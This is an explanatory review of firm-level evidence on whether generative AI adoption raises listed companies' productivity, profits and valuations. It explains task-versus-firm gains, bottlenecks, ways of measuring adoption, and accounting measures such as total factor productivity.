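# Generative AI adoption and the performance of listed companies: the firm-level evidence

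## From faster tasks to company results: the question and the terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Businesses have used it mainly since the US company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Economists have since asked whether adopting it raises companies' output per worker, profits or ratings from rating agencies. Much of this research concerns listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, because they must publish accounts that anyone can compare.

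People who get a generative AI tool for a particular task often do it much faster, yet the accounts of companies that use AI have changed little, or in ways that differ from study to study. Simple arithmetic explains much of this gap, but a few terms need defining first.

### Accounts and panels

US public companies have had to file a financial report on Form 10-Q for each of the first three quarters of their year since 1970, plus an annual report on Form 10-K, according to the law firm Pillsbury. These reports show revenue, costs, profit, assets and debts. Researchers calculate fourth-quarter revenue, costs and profit by subtracting the first three quarters from the annual totals. In May 2026 the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026), proposed letting companies report every six months instead. Four professors were still arguing against the proposal in late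 November, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Companies listed in the UK and the EU already have similar leeway, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Half-yearly reports would give researchers half as many data points per company.

None of these reports has a standard line for generative AI. Researchers have to work out which companies use it and when they started from other material, such as what managers tell investors on conference calls.

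They then arrange the accounts as panel data, which are repeated observations of the same firms over several years or quarters. A typical panel, from Rice and Guerrini's *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (2026), covers 13,331 listed firms from around the world and 292,598 firm-quarters between early 2010 and the end of 2025. That is about 22 quarters per firm out of a possible 64, so the record for most firms is far from complete. A panel allows researchers to compare each company with its own past. In a snapshot at a single point in time, companies that use AI might look better simply because large and fast-growing companies adopt it first. Rice and Guerrini found that adopters were larger and growing faster before they adopted.

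### Two kinds of AI in the same data

Most company panels cover more than generative AI. For years before ChatGPT, companies used machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, mainly to predict things such as which borrowers will default or how much stock a shop will need next week. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, mention a predictive tool that cut taxi drivers' search time by 5% by suggesting routes where they were most likely to find a customer. Such tools return a forecast or a recommendation, whereas generative tools produce content such as emails or code.

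The two also enter companies in different ways. A company that wants a forecasting system usually hires specialists and feeds the system its own data, while any employee with a browser can open a chatbot. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used a late-2024 survey of Danish workers in occupations where chatbots are useful. Among those whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor supplied the tools, about 40% had tried chatbots at work. A count of AI specialists on the payroll would miss all of that use.

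An estimate labelled "AI" may therefore cover more than generative AI. Rice and Guerrini, for example, searched for "machine learning" and "computer vision" as well as "ChatGPT". The University of Maryland's *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* summarizes research on AI-skilled employment at US public firms over 15 years. It reports that firms that raised their AI investment by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between firms, had productivity growth about one percentage point a year faster from 2018 to 2024. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, credits the finding to Tania Babina and colleagues. Nearly five of those seven years came before ChatGPT, so the figure can't be used to measure the effect of generative AI.

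### Large gains on tasks, small ones in the accounts

Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT was released, a large US software company gave its customer-support staff an assistant, built on a model from OpenAI's GPT family, that suggested replies during chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 of these agents and found that access to the assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. In 2023 Noy and Zhang found that people using ChatGPT took 40% less time on professional writing tasks and produced work rated 18% higher in quality. Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that programmers in field trials completed 26% more tasks when they had an AI assistant.

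Gains varied widely around these averages, from about 30% for the least skilled support agents to almost nothing for the best. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reported typical gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally less where researchers only observed a roll-out. They also noted that more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The tools have improved a great deal since most of these trials, which is a reason to expect larger gains now, at least on the tasks themselves.

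Gains are harder to find in company accounts. After ChatGPT's release, revenue growth at the AI adopters in Rice and Guerrini's panel was about 0.7 percentage points a year higher than at similar non-adopters, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study of the largest US listed companies, reports conflicting results. Outside the technology sector, companies with the deepest use of AI have a market value, relative to their assets, 47.8% higher than minimal users in one version of the analysis and 23% lower in another. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived.

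### Why a task gain shrinks on its way to the firm

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a rule for whole economies that also works, roughly, for one company. The productivity gain equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The rule rests on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting which says that an improvement in one part of production counts in proportion to that part's weight in the total. For a company it helps to split the share of tasks into three pieces:

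gain for the firm = cost saving on a task × share of labour cost affected × share of that work actually done with AI × labour's share of value added

Value added is revenue minus what the company pays other firms for materials and services. It covers wages, and the rest goes to owners, lenders and the upkeep of equipment. Labour's share of value added matters because a tool that saves working time can save only on wages.

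Suppose a company has value added of $100 million and spends $60 million of it on wages. Generative AI could help with tasks that account for 20% of the wage bill, or $12 million. Staff use it for half of that work, $6 million, and it makes that work 25% cheaper. The company saves $1.5 million, which is 1.5% of value added (0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.015). The 25% saving on the task becomes a 1.5% gain for the firm because the work done with AI accounts for only 6% of value added.

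The 25% time saving in the example is higher than the support-desk result implies, since an agent who resolves 15% more issues per hour spends 13% less time on each. But it fits what American workers report. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 39.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. The tools assisted 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2%. Without AI, the assisted work would have taken the sum of the two, about 8.5% of hours, so the saving was roughly a quarter. The company in the example saves 2.5% of its labour, close to the national 2.2%. The survey figures are workers' own estimates, though. Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* is the source of the 2.2%, ask users how many additional hours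 they would have needed to do the same work, which few people can know precisely.

The half is the least certain number. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, at least one in five workers used the tools, but in most of those cases fewer than half did. Exposure, the share of work that AI could do or speed up, explained only about half of the differences in use between workers. Employers also matter. In the Danish survey, 28% of workers used chatbots daily where the employer encouraged it and provided company tools and training, against 7% where the employer did none of these. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that people in experiments often get instructions and training that ordinary staff never receive.

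If staff use AI for a tenth of the affected work instead of half, the firm's gain drops from 1.5% to 0.3%. If they use it for all of that work, the gain rises to 3%. The rule multiplies its inputs, so the result changes in proportion to each one, and modest errors in two or three of them can double or halve the result.

Gains of this size are also hard to detect. Rice and Guerrini's estimate for revenue growth after ChatGPT has a standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance, of 0.84 percentage points. By the common 95% standard, an effect has to reach about 1.6 points a year to be distinguishable from zero. A company that gained 1.5% over three years would add half a point a year, well below that threshold. A null result in a company panel is therefore compatible with all the task experiments.

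### Bottlenecks

The rule assumes that the rest of the company can absorb the faster work, but often it cannot. If a team drafts thirteen documents a day instead of ten, and the one lawyer who approves them can read only ten, the company still sends out ten a day and the lawyer's backlog grows by three. According to *Queue & AI* (2026), AI lowers the average time per item but produces more items that take very long, and some work has to be redone. A reviewer's queue can therefore lengthen even as the average time per item falls.

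The best measurements of this come from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With the full set of tools, up to agents that work on their own, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (finished versions for users). In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no rise in total use of them.

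They explain the pattern with "weak links", meaning that output depends on the stage that AI has sped up least, here the people who review and release code. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, which means that one input cannot easily replace another. As an illustration, suppose finished software needs code and human review in equal weight, with that elasticity, and the amount of review stays fixed. Doubling the code then yields about 21% more software, and even unlimited code yields at most 26% more.

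AI tools do not always raise productivity, even on individual tasks. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced developers were 19% less productive with AI tools, though other studies of such tools found gains of 35–40%.

### Saved time that never becomes output

A company gains from an hour saved only if somebody fills the hour with useful work or the company stops paying for it. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported spending 3.8% less time working because of it. Since only 37.4% of workers were in that group, the saving across the whole workforce was 1.4%. The researchers also asked how much each person now produced compared with before, and the correlation between time saved and extra output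 was 0.008, practically zero. They interpret this to mean that workers mostly took the gain as on-the-job leisure. In that case, an employer pays the same wages for the same output, and its financial results do not change.

In Denmark, by contrast, 85% of chatbot users surveyed said they moved the time they saved to other job tasks. Yet when Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey to official pay records, they found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects above 2%. The other tasks may well have been worth doing. But the researchers' data on company finances stopped in 2022, so they could not check whether the employers sold or earned more, which is possible to check for listed companies.

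### What the rule leaves out

The calculation covers savings on work a company already does. It leaves out the price of the tools and the cost of training people and rearranging work, which can come years before any benefit (the "productivity J-curve"). Similarly, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use inside companies, cautions against equating fast adoption with immediate productivity change, because firms are still learning where the technology belongs in their work.

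The cost-savings formula also ignores new sales. A tool that helps a company launch a product or win customers can bring in revenue without making any existing task cheaper. This may be a serious omission, because the executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed attributed their gains mainly to innovation and demand, and less to cost cutting. If they are right, 1.5% could be too low for some companies, and the difference would be more likely to appear in revenue than in the wage bill.

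## What counts as adopting generative AI

Every study of adopters needs an adoption measure, a rule for deciding whether and when a firm started using AI. If researchers classify some AI users as non-adopters, or the reverse, the two groups look more alike than they are, and any effect of AI will usually look too small. If they date adoption too late, some of its effects fall into the "before" period.

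Researchers use six main kinds of evidence of adoption: the jobs a firm's employees do, keywords in its reports, passages classified by a language model, records of installed software, usage logs from AI providers, and surveys. A firm can easily count as an adopter by one measure but not by another.

### Exposure and installed software

Researchers can calculate a firm's exposure, or how much of its work AI could help with, without knowing what the firm has bought. They rate the tasks in each occupation and average the ratings over the firm's workforce. Suppose 30% of a company's employees are support agents, and AI could help with 60% of their work. The other 70% work in a warehouse, where AI could help with 10% of the work. The company's exposure is 25% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1).

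Rice and Guerrini describe a 2023 version in which Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang had ChatGPT itself rate the tasks, then applied the ratings to workforce data for individual companies. As a check, they looked at earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which managers talk to investors, and found that more exposed companies talked more about AI in 2023.

Exposure scores don't reflect a company's decisions about AI. Two banks with the same mix of jobs get the same score, even if one gives every employee a chatbot and the other blocks chatbots entirely. The scores also don't show when a company adopted AI. But a company can't raise its score by talking about AI, and the score can be calculated before any company adopts the technology, which makes it useful for studying how investors reacted to ChatGPT.

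Software records give a date for adoption. *AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, uses SWZD, a commercial database that lists the IT products at US company sites and their installation dates. SWZD interviews senior IT executives and adds information from websites, job postings and customer lists bought from software vendors. It estimates that it captures about 90% of global IT purchasing. The paper counts a firm as an adopter from the year when an AI product, such as the machine-learning library TensorFlow, first appears at any of its sites. By this rule, 518 of 2,600 listed US companies with patents adopted AI, the earliest in 2016.

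One installation by a small team is enough for the whole company to count as an adopter. The measure would probably miss companies that use only chatbots, which need no installation, but the sample ends in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Acharya and colleagues did not use job advertisements, another common source, because a company that already employs AI specialists, or recruits them without advertising, would look like a non-adopter.

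### From keywords to classified sentences

Most studies of listed companies measure adoption from what the companies write or say. The simplest approach is to count terms such as "artificial intelligence" in annual reports. This works for every company that publishes a report, but it picks up many sentences that have nothing to do with whether the company uses AI.

Many sentences that mention AI in earnings calls don't describe the company's own use of it. Rice and Guerrini's list of 176 AI terms flagged 279,857 sentences in about 340,000 calls. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify the sentences, and 58% of those it could label described the company's own use of AI. The others included "AI is top of mind for everyone today" and a greeting to listeners from a company called SES AI. The list also contains AI product names that are ordinary words, such as Runway and Falcon,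 so it would probably flag an airport operator discussing a new runway. Keyword counts can also miss a company that uses AI but calls it something else.

The number of adopters depends heavily on the definition. Of the 13,331 companies in the panel, 9,551 had at least one sentence with a keyword. After classification, 4,310 had at least one quarter with evidence of AI use. Only 2,756 met the stricter rule Rice and Guerrini prefer, which requires two such quarters in a row.

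GPT-4.1-mini receives each flagged sentence together with the sentences before and after it. It returns a 1 if the company is currently using, piloting or investing in AI, or hiring for a specific AI project. It returns a 0 for general commentary or for plans that will not materialise within three months. It also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. A quarter is AI-positive if any sentence in it gets a 1. Once a company has two AI-positive quarters in a row, it remains an adopter for the rest of the data.

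To test the classifier, Rice, Guerrini and an assistant labelled 500 flagged sentences by hand. In the June 2026 version of the study, the model agreed with them on 87.2% of the sentences. Agreement was 94–100% where the model's confidence score was very high or very low, but 71% where the score was 70–79. The March version reports 86.0% agreement and gives more detail on the errors. The researchers judged that 262 of the 500 sentences described real use. The published error rates imply that the model found about 241 of these and wrongly accepted about 49 of the other 238.

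Results on new sentences may be a little worse, since the researchers used the same 500 to choose among eighteen combinations of model and prompt. A more important problem is that one accepted sentence makes a quarter AI-positive. The model accepts about 21% of the sentences it should reject, and calls with any flagged sentences have about five on average. If errors were independent, a call with five irrelevant sentences would have a 68% chance of counting as evidence of use. They probably aren't independent within a call, so this is a rough guide, but it shows why Rice and Guerrini wanted a second quarter.

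The two-quarter rule drops companies that mention a real deployment once and then have no reason to bring it up again. It may also exclude companies that hold calls only every six months. Rice and Guerrini describe the rule in one place as two quarters in a row, which these companies could never meet, and in another as two calls in a row.

The classifier also does not separate generative AI from other kinds. Rice and Guerrini's examples of adoption include a generative AI customer-service bot at the Indian company Max Financial Services and models that the freight company XPO uses to improve the flow of goods through its network. Both count equally, although XPO's models look like predictive tools.

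### Scoring how deeply a company uses AI

A yes-or-no measure treats a pilot project the same as a complete reorganisation. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* instead scores adoption from 1 to 5 using companies' 10-K annual filings. The researchers chose these filings partly because US law forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements in them. They first extract every paragraph containing an AI keyword, because a filing can run to nearly a million tokens (short pieces of text, often words) and language models are less reliable on long documents. GPT-5-mini then gives each company one score per year based on all the extracted paragraphs for that year.

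| Score | Meaning | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of current use | Everest, an insurer, mentions only the cost of possible AI regulation |
| 2 | Exploring AI, or early steps in limited areas | Best Buy trains employees in AI so that they can help customers |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes | Fiserv, a payments company, uses AI in customer service and fraud prevention |
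| 4 | Use at production level, with explicit expectations of savings or revenue | FedEx uses AI to improve efficiency, and is testing sorting robots |
| 5 | AI is central to strategy and financial performance | Meta uses AI throughout its products and advertising tools |

Whether a company scores 3 or 4 depends partly on how it describes its use of AI. Fiserv describes AI that is already running, while part of the FedEx passage concerns tests, but FedEx scores higher because it connects AI with efficiency. A company whose lawyers prefer not to promise savings might stay at 3 however its employees use AI.

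The researchers checked the scores by hand and found them mostly in line with common expectations, but they don't report an agreement rate, as Rice and Guerrini do. Their main test compares the average score in each industry with two outside sources. The first is a Census Bureau survey in which businesses reported whether they used AI to produce goods or services. Across industries, the correlation between the scores and the survey was 0.76 in 2023–2024 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The second is payment data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards to more than 50,000 US businesses and can see which of them pay for AI products. The correlation with Ramp's data was 0.72 in 2023, 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025.

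These high correlations suggest that the scores rank industries in roughly the right order. They do not show whether the scores identify the right companies within an industry, which matters more because performance studies usually compare a company with others in its own sector. Both outside samples also consist mainly of businesses much smaller than those in the S&P 500, as the researchers acknowledge.

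In 2025, 11% of S&P 500 companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. A further 18% scored 1 in 2025. That year, 70% of software and services companies scored 5, while 85% of banks scored 3 and none scored 5. The researchers designed the scale to measure AI in a company's business processes, so a bank that gives every employee a chatbot would not score highly for that alone.

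Results from China show how much the threshold matters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence adoption and corporate ESG performance*, trained a Chinese language model on more than 38,000 sentences labelled "Applied", "Planned" or "General Mention". In a test on 500 deliberately ambiguous sentences, it identified "Applied" sentences more precisely than standard models did. They then counted a company as an adopter in any year when its annual report contained at least one "Applied" sentence. By this rule, more than 80% of Chinese listed companies were using AI in 2022. This doesn't show that Chinese companies were far ahead of the S&P 500, where the figure was 5%, because one sentence is a much lower threshold than a score of 4.

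### What the ChatGPT Enterprise logs show

Providers of AI tools can see who uses them without interpreting text. *How Organizations Use AI* matches accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, with financial data on US public companies. It counts companies as adopters if they set up a paid workspace between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, which paid the other two, professors at Columbia and Wharton, as contractors on the study. OpenAI treats its customer list as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't easily repeat the matching.

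The study compares 417 adopters with 11,784 non-adopters. The researchers took the adopters from a random sample of the matched accounts to avoid revealing too much about OpenAI's business, so these counts do not give an adoption rate. In 2024 the median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Compared with other companies in the same industry and year, those in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt.

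Adopters also spent more on research and development (R&D), with a median of $113 million against $10 million for non-adopters. Their median revenue was also about eleven times higher, so the R&D gap might only reflect company size. Better evidence comes from regressions that use the R&D each company had built up per employee by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Companies with more R&D per employee were more likely to adopt in 2024–2025, including outside technology and other research-heavy sectors, though the association was small. Companies with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to adopt.

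The logs don't cover personal accounts, other OpenAI subscriptions, software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, or any rival product. The researchers removed known customers of other OpenAI products from the comparison group, but a company that uses only Google's or Anthropic's tools counts as a non-adopter. If those companies are also large and research-heavy, the true differences between users and non-users of AI are bigger than the study's estimates.

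Measures of adoption based on a single provider probably miss more firms than they used to. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of paying businesses in the Ramp data levelled off after rising through most of 2025, and that by October 2026 more of them were paying Anthropic than any other provider. Payment records cover several providers, but they leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, and a $20 subscription counts as much as a company-wide contract in the adoption rate.

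Unlike the other measures, logs record how much people use the tool. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated rose roughly fourfold among companies that had adopted it by the start of that period. A yes-or-no measure would show no change for any of them. Seven of the 417 adopters had an account but sent no messages in the years that the study could match to their accounts. Larger companies were more likely to adopt the product but used it less per employee.

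### Why surveys give such different adoption rates

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides the most frequent official figures for the US. Every two weeks the bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, and in late 2025 about 20,000 replied each time. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of businesses were using AI in November 2025 and 24.6% between 21 September and 4 October 2026.

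Larger firms use AI more. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six Census Bureau surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of firms with 100–249 employees and 27.9% of those with 50–99. The rates for all the smaller groups were between 21% and 24%. The bureau does not report listed companies separately, and its largest size group includes firms much smaller than a typical S&P 500 company.

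The wording of the question has a large effect on the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes in late October. It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the rate rose to about 17% within weeks. Among manufacturers it more than doubled, presumably because most factories were using AI for tasks like emails and accounts before they used it in production. Rates from before and after the change are not comparable, and combining them into one series would falsely show a boom in adoption.

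The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order from President Trump, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share of businesses answering that they did not know then rose, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). It had already been 10–11% in late 2025.

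Other surveys and measures give much higher figures, although most of those below come from within a few months of each other.

| Share | Of what | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | US businesses using AI | Dec 2025 | Allen |
| 21% | S&P 500 companies scoring 4 or 5 | 2025 | *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* |
| 32% | US businesses using AI, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
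| about 35% | Listed companies worldwide with AI mentions in earnings calls | late 2025 | Rice and Guerrini |
| 41% | US workers using generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | Allen |
| 54% | US workers whose employer uses language models | Nov 2025 | Allen |
| 78% | US workers whose employer uses AI | Nov 2025 | Allen |

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) attributes the range mainly to what each survey counts. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56%. A survey that counts every firm once therefore mostly describes small businesses. The 54% and 78% figures, from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, are weighted by each firm's number of employees.

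Weighting can't be the whole explanation, however. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that weighting the same survey by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%, which covers 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. Most of the gap must come from the other differences Allen discusses. Some census respondents may still think the question concerns only substantial use. Executives may know more about what their company does than whoever fills in the census form. They may also feel some pressure to say it uses AI, now that investors expect it.

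In a similar survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, so a high adoption rate can coincide with very little use.

The right measure of adoption for a study of listed companies depends on what the study is trying to explain. If the outcome is revenue per employee, the share of employees who use the tools and how much they use them matter more directly than whether headquarters reports that the company uses AI at all.

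### Talk, personal accounts and the year 2012

Some firms talk about AI without adopting it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 earnings calls by 5,198 US companies. Around 95% of the sentences that connected AI with productivity referred to future gains, compared with about three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. A company that only predicts such gains has not adopted AI in any useful sense, but a keyword count would include it. Rice and Guerrini's rule should exclude it, unless its plans are less than three months away or it says it is already investing, which counts as adoption even if no employee has used a tool.

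Exaggerated claims, often called "AI washing", are harder to deal with. When a manager describes a deployment that doesn't exist, a good classifier and a careful human reader will both label the sentence as adoption. Rice and Guerrini's 87.2% measures whether the model and the researchers read sentences the same way, not whether the sentences were true, and they warn that disclosure is not the same as adoption. The legal risk of a false statement in a 10-K probably discourages outright invention, but companies can still make vague, enthusiastic claims. A better test would compare companies' statements with their own payment records or usage logs. The S&P 500 study's comparison with Ramp comes closest, but it uses industry averages.

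Conversely, a company that uses AI heavily but sees no reason to tell investors will count as a non-adopter in every measure based on its reports.

Employees may also use personal accounts that management does not know about or has not approved. Provider logs of company accounts, payment records, installed-software databases and company reports all miss this use, and only a survey of workers is likely to find it. Allen doubts that it still explains much of the gap between surveys, since so many executives now say that their firms use AI. It remains a problem for performance studies because some companies in the comparison group have staff who already use the tool. If AI does make those employees more productive, the measured difference between adopters and non-adopters will be too small. Whether to count such a company as an adopter depends on the research question, because its management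 has made no decision that a study could evaluate, but its output may still have changed.

Finally, an index labelled "generative AI" that is above zero in 2012 must be measuring something other than generative AI in the sense used here. OpenAI released its first GPT model only in 2018 and ChatGPT in 2022. Positive values for 2012 usually mean that the keyword list includes older terms, as Rice and Guerrini's does. Shen and colleagues, who also measure AI in general, find adopters as early as 2009. Such measures may still describe companies' use of data and software quite well.

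One check is whether the index rises sharply around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was released. In the St. Louis Fed's data, the share of sentences about productivity that mention AI was close to zero before ChatGPT and reached roughly 15% by the end of 2025. An index that climbs steadily from 2012 without such a break is probably measuring a longer trend towards digital technology. Even a sharp break is not conclusive, because after 2022 companies had a reason to start calling systems they had been running for years "AI".

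## What counts as performance: productivity, profit, market value and ratings

Researchers who agree on which companies use AI can still disagree about whether it helped, because they look at different outcomes. De Loecker and Syverson's *An Industrial Organization Perspective on Productivity* (2021) separates productivity, the rate at which a company turns inputs into output, from performance, a looser term that covers many measures. A company can improve on one measure and decline on another in the same year.

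A hypothetical company has 100 workers and revenue of $10 million. It spends $5 million on wages and $3 million on materials and outside services. Of the remaining $2 million, depreciation (the yearly loss in value of its equipment) takes $500,000, interest $300,000 and tax $300,000, which leaves net income of $900,000. The company has $8 million in assets on its books and $4 million in debts, so shareholders' equity is $4 million. Its shares are worth $12 million on the stock exchange.

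The company then buys a generative AI service for 1 a year. Staff finish some work faster, but the company dismisses nobody and sells the same amount as before.

| Measure | Formula | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | revenue ÷ employees | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value added per employee | (revenue − materials and bought-in services) ÷ employees | $70,000 | $69,000 |
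| Total factor productivity (TFP), before AI = 100 | value added ÷ (capital^0.3 × employees^0.7) | 100 | 98.6 |
| Asset turnover | revenue ÷ total assets | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Operating cost ratio | operating costs before depreciation ÷ revenue | 80% | 81% |
| EBITDA margin | earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation ÷ revenue | 20% | 19% |
| Net margin | net income ÷ revenue | 9.0% | 8.3% |
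| Return on equity | net income ÷ shareholders' equity | 22.5% | 20.6% |
| Tobin's q | (market value of shares + debt) ÷ book value of assets | 2.0 | 2.0 |

No measure improves, although the staff work faster. The accounts record the fee but not the saved time.

### One change at a time

Each column below starts from the company with AI and changes one thing. In the first, competitors force it to cut prices by 3%, and it sells the same number of units. In the second, it hands the work of 20 support staff to a contractor who charges exactly what their wages cost. In the third, it dismisses four people and the others absorb their work. In the fourth, its share price rises by 25%. The share price stays fixed in the first three columns, though real investors would react.

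| Measure | Price cut | Outsourcing | Layoffs | Share price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | $97,000 | $125,000 | $104,200 | $100,000 |
| Value added per employee | $66,000 | $73,800 | $71,900 | $69,000 |
| TFP, before AI = 100 | 94.3 | 98.5 | 101.4 | 98.6 |
| Asset turnover | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Operating cost ratio | 83.5% | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| EBITDA margin | 16.5% | 19% | 21% | 19% |
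| Net margin | 6.2% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Return on equity | 15.0% | 20.6% | 24.4% | 20.6% |
| Tobin's q | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The measures differ most in the outsourcing case. Revenue per employee is 25% higher than before AI, TFP is 1.5% lower and asset turnover is the same. Profit is lower, but only because of the AI fee. A researcher who used revenue per employee alone would mistake the move of 20 people to another company's payroll for a large productivity gain.

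Layoffs improve every measure except asset turnover and Tobin's q. In this case the company produces the same output with fewer people, and the wages it saves are twice the AI fee.

### How researchers estimate total factor productivity

Revenue per employee and value added per employee both count a single input, labour. A company that buys more machines can raise them without using anything more efficiently. TFP counts capital too. Researchers usually assume a Cobb-Douglas production function:

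value added = TFP × capital^a × labour^b

The exponents a and b are output elasticities. If b is 0.7, then 1% more labour raises value added by about 0.7%. TFP is the part of value added that capital and labour don't explain, so it also includes measurement errors and the effects of any input missing from the data. Some researchers use revenue instead of value added and include materials as a third input. In that version, with a materials elasticity of 0.3, the AI fee lowers the invented company's TFP by 1.0% instead of 1.4%.

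Company accounts do not show elasticities, but income shares can be used to estimate them. The invented company pays 50 of its original value added of 70 in wages, which suggests an elasticity of about 0.7 for labour and leaves 0.3 for capital. According to Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, this method requires perfect competition and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output).

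The alternative is to estimate a and b with a regression across many companies, but a company's choice of inputs depends on how productive it is. Suppose two companies own the same equipment, but one has better managers, which the researcher can't see. The better-managed company is more productive, so it hires more people. The regression attributes some of the output from better management to the extra workers, so b comes out too high and the better-managed company's TFP looks lower than it is.

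A common correction, by Levinsohn and Petrin, infers productivity from purchases of materials. Managers know how productive their company is and buy more materials when it is doing well, so among companies with the same capital, higher purchases should indicate higher productivity. Adding purchases to the regression holds productivity roughly constant while the researcher estimates b. A further step estimates a, assuming that managers settled this year's capital before they learned of this year's surprises. *The sustainability payoff of AI*, by Jian, Lu and colleagues, applies the method industry by industry to Chinese listed companies. Acharya and colleagues use a later version that estimates a and b in one step, after removing the average for each industry and year.

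A company's purchases can be a misleading clue to its productivity, since it may also buy more because demand has jumped. Doraszelski and Li (2025), in *A Generalized Control Function Approach to Production Function Estimation*, offer a method for cases where hidden demand shocks move together with productivity, and their simulations show that ignoring the problem can cause a large bias. AI fees may add to the difficulty because they are a bought-in service, so an adopter's purchases can rise before its productivity does.

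Syverson thinks the choice of method for measuring productivity usually matters little because producers differ so much. In the average US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of TFP makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. That helps when ranking plants, but an AI effect of one or two per cent is small enough for the method to matter.

De Loecker and Syverson note that listed companies' accounts do not always measure labour well or separate it cleanly from bought-in inputs, and that most listed companies make several products without reporting which inputs went into each. Time that staff spend learning a new tool also counts as labour, even though the accounts record no output from it.

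### Prices mixed with quantities

Accounts show how much money a company took, and almost never how many units it sold at what price. Productivity measured from revenue, TFPR, therefore combines physical productivity, TFPQ, with the company's price P. In logarithms:

TFPR = ln P + TFPQ

The price cut in the table lowers measured TFP (TFPR) from 98.6 to 94.3, but TFPQ doesn't change because the same staff ship the same goods. TFPR falls by more than 3% because the whole price cut comes out of value added, which is smaller than revenue.

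The usual remedy is to divide revenue by a price index for the industry. If every company in the industry cuts its prices by 3%, the index falls by 3% and the remedy works. If only one company does, the index barely moves and the cut looks like lost output. Conversely, a company that can charge more because of its brand looks more efficient than it is.

Measuring productivity by revenue could hide a real effect of AI. If AI lowers a company's costs and competitors force it to pass on the saving, its customers benefit but its revenue productivity may not rise at all. According to Syverson, more efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue-based measures usually understate how much producers differ in physical efficiency.

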